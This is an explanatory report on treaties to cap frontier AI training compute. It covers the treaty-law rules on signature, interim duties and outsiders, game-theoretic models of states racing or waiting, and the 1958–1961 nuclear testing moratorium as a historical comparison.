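# States that keep developing while others wait: outsiders and timing in agreements to limit frontier AI training

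## What would a limit on frontier training restrict, and whom would it bind?

An agreement to limit frontier AI training would commit states to cap the computation that anyone on their territory may use to train a single AI model. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects proponents' reasons for making the cap international: the AI chip supply chain crosses many borders, a dangerous model would do harm well outside the country that built it, and competing states may neglect safety to keep up. Experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are, such as people losing control of AI systems altogether.

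Even if every party to such an agreement keeps its word, two kinds of state can spoil it.

If the United States, China and most of Europe accept a cap, a state with a few large data centres might still decline to sign. Its developers would start well behind, but they would narrow the gap by training ever larger models while the others hold back. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses a similar scenario, in which NATO's members and China sign and a few states with much weaker but still usable AI industries stay out.

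Suppose a state intends to join, and its government learns in March that the cap will bind from the following January. The country's largest developer had planned a training run for next year that the cap would forbid, so it buys every chip it can find, drops its smaller projects and finishes the run in December. The state then joins having broken no rule, with a model that no party may build from that day on.

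How much either state can gain depends on what the cap counts and on the day it starts to bind.

### What the cap counts

Most proposals limit the amount of computation used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication, and the total measures the scale of the training run. A compute limit forbids any run whose total exceeds a stated number.

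A standard approximation gives the total from two quantities:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that the model processes during training. The formula multiplies by six because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. The formula leaves out some overhead. If a model uses only some of its parameters on any given token, only those count.

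Suppose an agreement set an illustrative limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the limit. The developer could train the same model on up to about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model twice the size, trained on the original 15 trillion tokens, would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would be prohibited.

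There is little agreement on where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in proposals for international agreements, although some trigger oversight rather than a ban. Domestic rules have set thresholds at or above the top of that range. The European Union's AI Act puts models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a "systemic risk" class, and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order required reporting at 10²⁶. The run in the example would fall below both domestic thresholds but would be nine thousand times the lowest threshold in the international proposals.

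Proposals to limit frontier training usually control chips and data centres, even when their real concern is what the models can do, mostly because computation is easier to measure and restrict than the alternatives. Nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data, and the design of a training algorithm is hard to quantify. Computation needs hardware, which Scholefield and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work on compute governance, call "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A big data centre is detectable because it is a large building with a large electricity supply. Buyers can be excluded because the chip supply chain is concentrated, so a handful of suppliers can refuse a customer. Computation is quantifiable because the number of chips, multiplied by their speed and running time, gives a ceiling on what anyone can have trained. If one chip sustains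 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand of them finish the example run in about 26 days, and one thousand need most of a year. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds therefore has some idea of the largest run it could have hidden.

A compute limit slows the growth of capability but does not stop it. Finke expects models to keep improving even under a limit below what developers commonly use, because better data and better algorithms get more out of each operation. If new methods halve the computation needed for a given result, a run at 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what once took 2 × 10²⁵. Proposals try to compensate by revising the limit. One draft treaty has its parties meet at least once a year to do this, and some researchers want a revision every couple of months. Experts also disagree about what to count. Scholefield and colleagues note that some would include only the main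 training phase, while others would add the later refinement of the model and the computation it uses when it runs. Under the narrower count, a developer could stay below the limit in the main phase and use as much computation as it liked afterwards.

A training cap also does not cover military AI or the use of existing models. Rules on use govern what people do with a model, such as whether an employer may let it screen job applicants. Rules on military AI govern weapons and command, such as whether a human must approve a strike. A state could accept both kinds of rule and still train without limit, or it could comply fully with a training cap and build an existing model into a missile.

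In early October 2026, no agreement to limit frontier training bound any state. Finke had to assume one to study it. Many of the international initiatives that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed in 2025 rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

### When a treaty starts to bind

A state becomes bound by a treaty in steps, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for those steps.

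1. During negotiation, delegates draft and adopt a text. A state that takes part accepts no limit by doing so, and its developers may train as they like.
2. Signature usually comes next, subject to later ratification. It makes the state a signatory, and a signature of this kind commits it neither to ratify nor to comply, as Bradley (2011), in *Treaty Signature*, explains. (Newspapers often call the parties to a treaty its "signatories", which hides exactly this difference.) Signature does trigger a weaker interim duty.
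3. Ratification is the state's formal consent, often after a vote at home; in the United States a treaty usually needs two thirds of the Senate. If too few other states have ratified, the cap still does not bind. The interim duty continues, provided that entry into force does not drag on unduly.
4. Entry into force makes the state a party, and from that moment the cap is law for it. Each treaty can set its own condition. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states. Where a text has no such condition, every negotiating state must consent first. A state that joins later normally takes on the obligations from the date of its own consent.
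5. Withdrawal ends the obligation, on the terms that the treaty lays down or with the consent of all parties. A treaty with no exit clause generally allows no exit, unless the parties meant to permit one or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then the leaving state owes twelve months' notice.

A treaty can take many years to enter into force after it is signed. The law of the sea convention was signed in 1982 and entered into force in 1994 (Rydberg 2024, *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and nine have not, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington arms-control group. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it forty years later. By contrast, a developer with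 enough chips can complete a large training run in weeks or months.

### What a signatory owes in the meantime

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers this gap. A state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Rydberg treats the rule as customary law, so it binds even states that never joined the Vienna Convention. On a first reading, the rule seems to forbid the December training run.

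Signing a limit on frontier training probably doesn't oblige a state to stop training before the limit enters into force, or at least nobody could count on it. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention only bars signatories from acts that would "defeat" a treaty's object and purpose, which is a high bar, and the convention doesn't define the word. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has ever held that a state violated Article 18. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call the provision one of the most opaque in the convention and say the consequences of a breach are as unclear as the breach itself. J. L. Brierly, the first of the lawyers the United Nations appointed to draft the convention, thought the duty was moral rather than legal.

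Bradley concludes from the drafting history that the later drafters intended a narrow obligation. A signatory must not change the status quo so much that it can no longer comply properly after ratification, or that the other parties lose much of what they bargained for. Until ratification, it need not follow the treaty itself, or even its most important provisions. A 1935 Harvard study that informed the convention illustrates a breach with a state that signs a promise to demilitarise a border zone and then moves more arms into it while ratification is pending.

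If a developer finishes an oversized run in December, the state can still obey the cap in January, because the cap covers only future runs. There is therefore no breach under the first half of Bradley's test. The second half is harder to settle. Manfred Lachs, a Polish jurist who took part in the drafting, considered a case in which several states sign a treaty to reduce their armed forces and one enlarges its own before ratifying. He thought this was a violation because it undid the basic presumption of the agreement. If the parties accepted a training cap because of where each stood at signature, the December run undoes that presumption in much the same way. Lachs's example is the closest in the record to a rush before an AI limit, but it is a single remark from a drafting session, and a state that wanted to train would have a respectable legal argument for going ahead.

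The state can also end the duty by announcing that it will not join. The United States signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000, then told the UN Secretary-General in writing in 2002 that it did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations from its signature. Russia made a similar public statement about the START II arms treaty that same year, after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Rydberg reports that at the conference that drew up the Vienna Convention, the French delegation suggested that the most obvious way for a state to show it would not join was to defeat the treaty's purpose. Others objected that this would leave Article 18 without effect.

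Lawyers disagree about what a signatory may do even in the easy case of nuclear testing. A signatory of the test ban that explodes a nuclear weapon does exactly what the treaty prohibits. Most lawyers think Article 18 rules this out, but Carlson (2019) notes that the view "is not universally accepted". The question became pressing in October 2025, when President Trump instructed the Department of Defense to resume nuclear weapons testing on an "equal basis" with China and Russia (VCDNP 2026). The Arms Control Association (2025) replied that a test would violate the American obligation as a signatory, but it is unclear whether the United States still has that obligation. Rydberg recounts that after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, the Secretary of State wrote to some of the other signatories that the country would not ratify it but would continue to meet its obligations as a signatory.

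A further rule favours whoever trains early. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not apply to acts that a party completed before the treaty entered into force for it, unless the parties intended otherwise. A limit on training alone would therefore not cover a finished training run or the resulting model, though a treaty could also restrict the model's possession or use. Negotiators can override Article 28 by setting a cut-off date in the text to determine which earlier runs count as permitted.

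States can also use Article 25 instead of relying on the interim duty in Article 18. Article 25 lets them apply a treaty, or chosen parts of it, provisionally before it enters into force. A provision applied this way is binding and enforceable, and Rydberg reports a general view that it protects a pending treaty better than the interim duty does. Signatories could apply the compute limit from the day they sign. The weakness is that, unless the states agree otherwise, any of them can stop applying it provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

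### What an outsider owes

Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 requires consent to an obligation to be express and in writing. A treaty rule can bind states that never agreed to it only if it becomes customary law, which takes a long time, if it happens at all. Twenty-three years after the test ban opened for signature, Carlson still called it disputable whether the ban had become custom. A new compute limit would start without that history.

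So the outsider in the first example breaks no law by training, and the parties have to influence it by other means. Finke expects them to press the remaining states to sign because the risks fall on everyone.

An outsider can also give parties grounds to leave the treaty. Article 62 allows a party to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke considers an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties one of the likelier ways to meet that test. But the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had spent months arguing about outsiders could hardly claim that they had not foreseen one catching up. An explicit withdrawal clause avoids this problem. Finke proposes one with four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that a party that sees an outsider start to build can be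 free of the limit before the new site is running.

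## Why would a state keep developing while others wait?

An outsider that keeps training breaks no law, so its choice depends on what it expects to gain and what it expects the others to do. Simple games make both explicit. In these games, two states each choose either to wait (hold their developers to a compute limit) or to develop without a limit. Each state faces four possible outcomes, which game theorists label with letters. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

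| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| T: it develops, the other waits | 5 | 3 |
| R: both wait | 3 | 5 |
| P: both develop | 1 | 1 |
| S: it waits, the other develops | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by developing, regardless of what the other state does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the other develops. Both states therefore develop and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had waited. In the assurance game, a state still does better by developing if the other develops, but it does better by waiting if the other waits. So either both wait or both develop, and in either case neither state gains by changing course alone.

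### What a state must believe

The two games differ in whether T is larger than R, which for AI depends on how dangerous a state thinks its own development is. Suppose developing alone is worth 5 if nothing goes wrong, a catastrophe would subtract 20, and the state puts the probability of catastrophe at q. Then T is 5 − 20q, which falls below R, the payoff of 3 from mutual waiting, once q passes 10%. A government that puts the risk at 2% is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while one with the same interests that puts it at 20% is in an assurance game.

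Much of the argument over racing is about which payoff table applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing adds to the risks, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that one state's racing makes the other more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma.

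The assurance game still doesn't guarantee restraint. If a state thinks the other will wait with probability p, waiting earns it 5p on average and developing earns 3p + (1 − p), so it should wait only if p is above one third. If it fears that being left behind would mean domination by its rival, and S is −10 instead of 0, it needs to be about 85% sure that the other will wait. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) likewise argues that restraint is rational for Washington and Beijing only if each is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

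A bigger potential catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a state wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and everyone suffers if the technology fails. In that model, the players race as if the risk were absent, however large it is. The small game above shows how this can happen. Suppose a state is certain that its rival will build the dangerous system anyway, and that joining in adds nothing to the danger. It then loses 20q whether it waits or develops, so its choice depends only on the remaining payoffs, which are 1 for developing and 0 for waiting.

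### How quickly the others must find out

States face this choice repeatedly, so a state deciding whether to develop now has to consider how the others will respond later. Suppose each of two states promises to wait as long as the other does, and to race forever once it discovers a violation. Let d be the weight a state puts on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. If d = 0.9, the later payoff counts for 90% as much, because the government is impatient or because the contest may end before then. A violator earns T in each of the k periods before the other state finds out, and P in each period after that.

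Waiting forever is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R / (1 − d).

Violating is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Waiting is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half. At d = 0.9, restraint survives a delay of six periods (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A violator who escapes notice for six periods averages about 2.87 per period, less than the 3 from waiting, but one who escapes notice for seven averages about 3.09. Restraint can survive longer delays when states are more patient. The longest tolerable delay is three periods at d = 0.8 and thirteen at d = 0.95.

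The condition also applies to an outsider that trains openly. For that outsider, k is the time the other states need to notice, agree on a response and restart their own training.

All this depends on the violator's payoff falling from 5 to 1 once the others respond. If developing alone for one period gives a state a lead nobody can ever close, the others can't lower its payoff by racing. It then earns 5 in every period instead of 3, and no amount of patience or inspection makes waiting the better choice.

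A state may keep developing even when it is far from certain that doing so would bring a decisive lead. Suppose inspectors find every violation after a single period, and one period of developing alone has probability q of winning the contest permanently. With d = 0.9, violating then averages 1.4 + 3.6q per period, so waiting is the better choice only if q is below about 44%. If permanent victory is worth 20 per period instead of 5, that threshold falls to about 9%. A government that sees even a modest chance of a decisive lead may therefore refuse to rely on inspectors, however good they are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accordingly compares agreements by weighing how much the first state to defect raises its chance of winning against the added risk of catastrophe.

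In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that a response wipes out the violator's gains. Their model has two firms, though they think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can race or hold its AI to the pace of safety research, and sees its rival's progress only after a lag. A firm that races in secret keeps its lead even after the rival finds out and races too. When the risk of disaster is low, restraint fails however short the lag is. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if the lag is short enough, much as in the simple game. At high risk, it can last however long the lag is.

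### When knowing more makes a race worse

Better information is the obvious remedy for a detection problem, but it has a drawback. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, teams cannot choose to wait and decide only how careful to be.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Going from full safety to none adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ is high, winning depends more on capability than on skipping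 precautions.

In the model, two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 take full precautions and face no risk of disaster if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

A team that knows it is weak can only hope to win by taking risks with safety, so if both teams are weak, the winner will have taken those risks. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader always wins, but it must cut safety to stay ahead of a close rival. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more means full precautions.

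The no-information case is the safest at every setting, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. Adding teams usually increases the risk. In the no-information case, the risk rises from zero to 60% when there are five teams instead of two.

The model makes strong assumptions. There is one race with one prize, every team is equally hostile to every other, and each chooses its safety level once. Most importantly, no team can see what another does and respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows responses, and visibility then helps. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, but if detection is very slow, the race can continue until disaster.

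The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of race. Knowing that a rival is close pushes the leader to take risks when nobody can call off the race, while knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too when the competitors can do so. Treaty inspectors would probably learn both how close a rival is and whether it has stopped. Even news of stopping can encourage delay, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that isn't sure its rival will ever stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and somewhat faster detection reduces what the firm loses by waiting.

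### Why large agreements can unravel

With more than two states, another problem is how many will join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In these models, such treaties achieve little more than having no agreement when many countries share a resource, and stable coalitions tend to be small when the gains from cooperation are large.

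*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a version simple enough to work by hand. Suppose each of five identical countries loses 4 by waiting and gains 3 for every country that waits, itself included. A country that waits alone gets 3 − 4 = −1, so none does. If two sign a treaty and wait, each gets 6 − 4 = 2, while the three outsiders get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get 9 − 4 = 5, so it stays out. If one member quit, the other would stop waiting too and both would get nothing, so neither quits. The treaty is therefore stable with two members, and the five countries get a total of 22. They would get 55 if they all waited.

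If the cost of waiting rises to 14, each of the five countries gets 15 − 14 = 1 when they all wait. If one quits, the other four would each get 12 − 14 = −2 by continuing to wait, so they stop too. Because quitting would end the agreement, nobody quits, and all five join a treaty that produces a total gain of just 5. In this model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of waiting divided by the benefit from each country that waits. Members can credibly threaten to stop waiting after a departure only when they would gain nothing by continuing, and in that case they gain little even when every member waits.

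Barrett assumes that countries are identical, that each makes an all-or-nothing choice, and that nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefits. In his model, members of the agreement keep their promises, but after one leaves, the rest always do what is best for them jointly, so they can't commit to a punishment that would hurt them.

These assumptions only partly fit frontier AI. Only a few states have enough chips to matter, which makes cooperation easier. But the benefit of restraint depends on which states join. Restraint by ten states without data centres achieves almost nothing, and one strong outsider might undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. If the benefit appears only when the last capable state joins, that state can't get it by staying out, and the problem is closer to an assurance game than to Barrett's.

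Economists have also questioned how general the result is. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows that no more than three countries join when cost curves have the usual shapes and benefits rise linearly, but that other plausible cost curves allow coalitions of any size. Pavlova and de Zeeuw find that unequal countries can also form large stable coalitions, though the additional members contribute little.

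A participation threshold deters holdouts only if they believe the other countries will stick to it. Suppose the five-country treaty, with the cost back at 4, takes effect only after all five ratify. If the threshold holds, a country that refuses gets nothing instead of 11, so everyone should ratify. But if one refuses anyway, the other four could get 8 each by lowering the threshold and going ahead without it, and the holdout would get 12. The holdout can foresee this, so it may not believe the four will keep the threshold.

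Trade measures encourage countries to join a treaty by penalizing those that stay outside. In the example, an outsider loses 1 by joining a treaty with two or more members. If each member imposes a tariff that costs an outsider 0.4 and the member nothing, three members' tariffs total 1.2, which outweighs that loss, so a fourth country wants to join, and then a fifth. Two members' tariffs total only 0.8, so the treaty stays at two. The treaty can therefore end up with two members or five, depending on whether enough countries join together. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) likewise finds that linking trade to the supply of a global public good produces a coordination game at best.

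The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is Barrett's real example of trade sanctions that deterred free riders. The invented tariffs are more favourable to members than real ones, because they cost members nothing and outsiders never retaliate. *Boon or Bane?* notes that most studies favouring tariffs assume no retaliation. Eichner and Pethig's *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (2015) finds in simulations that an embargo may be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how unequal the countries are.

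### Four kinds of outsider

The games describe states with different reasons for staying out, and a measure that works on one may do nothing to another.

A free rider agrees that unrestrained training is dangerous and is glad that others have stopped. It stays out because it gets the safety anyway, like the three outsiders in Barrett's example. It may not be training large models, and a small state might stay out just to avoid paying for inspections. Penalties can persuade a free rider to join, as can a credible risk that the agreement will collapse without it.

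A challenger that is behind wants to catch up, and other states' restraint is its best chance. A limit that takes effect now would lock in its inferior position, which is one reason people give for expecting China to refuse. Fear of falling behind also affects people in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had paired participants choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and appetite for risk alone did not explain the unsafe choices. However, the participants were individuals rather than states, and each one's unsafe choices put only that person at risk.

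A state that is behind and keeps developing may still be willing to slow down later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a cooperative outcome in which the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both slow down together. Other governments would struggle to tell such a follower from one that intends to overtake the leader.

A holdout would join if the members paid it enough. In the five-country example with two treaty members, a third country loses 1 by joining, but its restraint raises each existing member's payoff by 3. The two members could together pay it anything between 1 and 6, and all three would come out ahead. A holdout that understands this will ask for nearly 6, and once it is paid, the two remaining outsiders have good reason to ask for payment too.

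A state that doubts the risk may not see a dilemma. If it thinks AI is mostly beneficial, it may prefer a race to everyone waiting, which makes P larger than R. The right-hand side of the repeated-game condition is then greater than one, and d^k can never reach it. Better detection will not make such a state wait, because it prefers the threatened punishment to the agreement. It would wait only if evidence changed its mind, it were compensated, or it lacked chips.

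Some developers dismiss safety concerns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed such concerns, and warns that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone. The survey counted programmes rather than states, though, and many programmes have far less computing power than a frontier training run needs. Even the suspicion that a rival will never stop can lead to a race. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, when each firm has too little trust that the other is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms would in fact have stopped.

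### Does one outsider make waiting irrational?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international halt to superintelligence development. It also addresses the strongest objection to its plan, which is that if a single careless project anywhere can cause a global catastrophe, one outsider can make every party's restraint useless, and the cautious states would have slowed down only to let a reckless one take the lead.

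That conclusion holds only if an outsider can gain an advantage before the parties respond. Suppose the parties stop when they are two years ahead, an outsider then advances at half their former pace, and the parties would need a year to notice, agree and restart. They can wait three years before giving the order to resume and still be level with the outsider when their training restarts. If they had been only six months ahead, they couldn't wait at all without falling behind. So the claim is right about close rivals but not about outsiders in general. For the same reason, it is also right whenever a short period of sole development could be decisive.

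In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose nearest rival is far behind likewise has no reason to cut safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle, so a leader that pauses reduces the danger even if a weaker rival carries on. When the risk is high enough, a leader level with safety research gains by briefly slowing to the pace of that research, even if its rival never stops racing. At intermediate risk, the leader loses by slowing, though sometimes by very little. In one example, its payoff is 0.3396 if it keeps to that pace until the rival catches up and then races again, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. These results are illustrations with chosen parameters, and nobody knows which level of risk applies to real AI development.

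The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that the parties can keep outsiders weak. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would control the supply of advanced chips, and a state without those chips could not finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time. The team concedes that outsiders could improve their algorithms until they needed far fewer chips, and that even a few researchers moving abroad could speed this up. It expects a state short of chips to need "many years" to cancel the coalition's advantage, but gives no calculation. It also accepts that if the leading country halted alone, the second-place country would catch up and continue.

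Time to respond is also of little value unless someone uses it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because the leader gives up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. If safety research does not advance while the parties wait, the outsider gets closer and the parties gain nothing from waiting.

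## What happened when some nuclear powers stopped testing and others did not?

Several times since 1958, some nuclear powers have stopped testing their weapons while at least one other continued. These are the closest historical cases to the games above. States improved their bombs by testing them, and other states could usually detect a large test. Each government that had stopped had to decide whether to keep waiting while another learned more.

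### 1958: the Soviet Union stops first

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other two nuclear powers, the United States and Britain, to do the same. It gave up little by stopping then, because it had finished its largest test series so far only days earlier. The United States was about to start a large series of its own.

The United States kept testing after the Soviet Union stopped. Meade, in *Hardtack I*, counts 35 tests in the American series, the last on 18 August. Four days later President Eisenhower announced a twelve-month suspension, which he might extend year by year. Under the terms described by Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the Soviet Union and Britain had to stop as well, and the three countries would begin negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva on 31 October. All three then carried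 out last-minute tests in September and October, so the original Soviet halt, which nobody had joined, lasted about half a year. At the end of September Edward Teller, the physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, told American officials that the laboratory had several small tactical and defensive devices to test before the deadline.

Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* counts 116 tests worldwide in 1958, up from 55 the year before. The United States conducted 77, the Soviet Union 34 and Britain 5. The deadline can't explain the whole increase, because Hardtack I was over before Eisenhower set it. But Meade notes that the announcement was no surprise, so American planners may have been hurrying before it came.

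The debate in Washington over whether to stop testing was largely about whether a halt would preserve the American lead. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised in March 1958 that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a halt would preserve an advantage. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, thought that only further testing could preserve it. Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, the commission's former chairman, that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". State Department analysts suspected that Moscow saw a ban as a way to keep a fourth country from getting the bomb with little sacrifice of its own.

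### 1958–1961: a halt nobody could check

The three powers kept their moratorium (a declared halt without a treaty) for two years and ten months while their diplomats argued over how to verify a permanent halt. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Underground tests were harder to verify because a small explosion and a small earthquake produce similar tremors, so somebody might have to visit the site to tell which it was. The scientists had left open who would staff the posts and who would decide on a visit. The Soviet Union wanted its own people at the posts on its territory and, at first, a veto over inspections.

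In January 1959 the Americans announced that secret tests looked much harder to detect than before, because data from their underground tests the previous autumn indicated that many more earthquakes than expected would resemble explosions. That July, Eisenhower's science adviser told him that unless inspectors investigated about 1,715 events a year in the Soviet Union, they would have a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. In theory, a tester could also muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavity, making 100 kilotons look like half a kiloton, although even a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres.

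Part of the inspection dispute was based on wrong earthquake figures. Burr and Montford recount that the US Air Force office responsible for them had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the numbers, but the American work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

From 1960 the two sides bargained over how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans and the British first asked for about 20, which would have covered a fifth of the unidentified events above an agreed size. In 1961 they were willing to go as low as 12, and by the end of 1962 they were asking for eight to ten. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle at five. The Soviet Union offered three in July 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961, then offered two or three in late 1962. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies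 and admitted in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The gap had narrowed to two or three inspections a year, but Burr and Montford doubt that closing it would have produced a treaty, because the sides disagreed about so much else.

The testing halt depended on goodwill. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he chose not to. The most promising summit collapsed in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. By the summer of 1961 the two countries were in a crisis over West Berlin, and each leader's military was pressing him to test. Kennedy told his National Security Council in early August that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about opinion at the United Nations.

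Kennedy had not yet decided whether to resume testing when the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would. It exploded its first device on 1 September and completed 59 tests by the end of the year, including one on 30 October with a yield of 50 megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT). American sensors detected the first explosion almost at once. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would not require inspectors. After the third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. The first American test followed on 15 September and yielded only 2.6 kilotons. American tests in the atmosphere did not start until 25 April 1962. Fedchenko counts 178 tests in 1962, the most in any year, with 96 by the United States and 79 by the Soviet Union.

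### Did preparing during the halt pay off?

Judging by the pace of 59 tests in four months and the one-day notice, the Soviet Union must have prepared while the moratorium was in force. Some American officers suspected that it had also tested in secret, but Fedchenko lists no Soviet explosion in 1959 or 1960. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA, could not reassure Kennedy at the time, saying it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence noticed a small test.

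Preparation gave the Soviet Union almost eight months in which it tested in the atmosphere and the United States did not. The Americans knew of the violation at once, but they needed that time to decide on a response and to get ships, aircraft and devices ready in the Pacific. In the repeated game, the delay k includes both the time to detect a violation and the time to respond, and in 1961 it was nearly all response time.

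The Soviet head start seems to have been worth less than the Americans first feared. In December 1961 American and British experts agreed that the United States still held the overall nuclear advantage, but thought the Soviet Union could take it within two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. They worried most about a Soviet defence against long-range missiles. In a study the following April, State Department analysts judged such a breakthrough unlikely. They thought the Soviet Union might manage to defend key centres such as Moscow, but that the United States could answer with decoys. They considered the Soviet gains mainly political and psychological. In July 1962 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, still believed that a complete test ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead.

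These are all American judgements, but Soviet officials gave a compatible account. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said his country had resumed testing because the Americans were ahead in weapons development. By the end of 1958 the United States had conducted 194 tests and the Soviet Union 83. The Soviet Union thus behaved like the challenger described earlier, which would stay behind under a freeze. It caught up a little in eight months, but it would have needed two or three years to overtake the United States.

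When the United States later accepted a treaty, it kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready to resume atmospheric tests in an emergency, because it had been slow to do so before. Burr and Montford estimate that this programme, which ran until 1993, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

France's part in the breakdown of the moratorium is harder to establish. France had never joined it, and exploded its first device on 13 February 1960, two more that year and another two in 1961. Because France belonged to NATO, Moscow could complain that the West was still testing while the Soviet Union waited. But the Soviet explanations reported by Burr and Montford and by the State Department concern the United States, specifically its lead in weapons and Kennedy's military build-up. Five early French tests could not have changed the balance between two countries that had conducted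 nearly 280 between them. The Soviet Union probably used the French tests to justify resuming its own, rather than resuming because of them.

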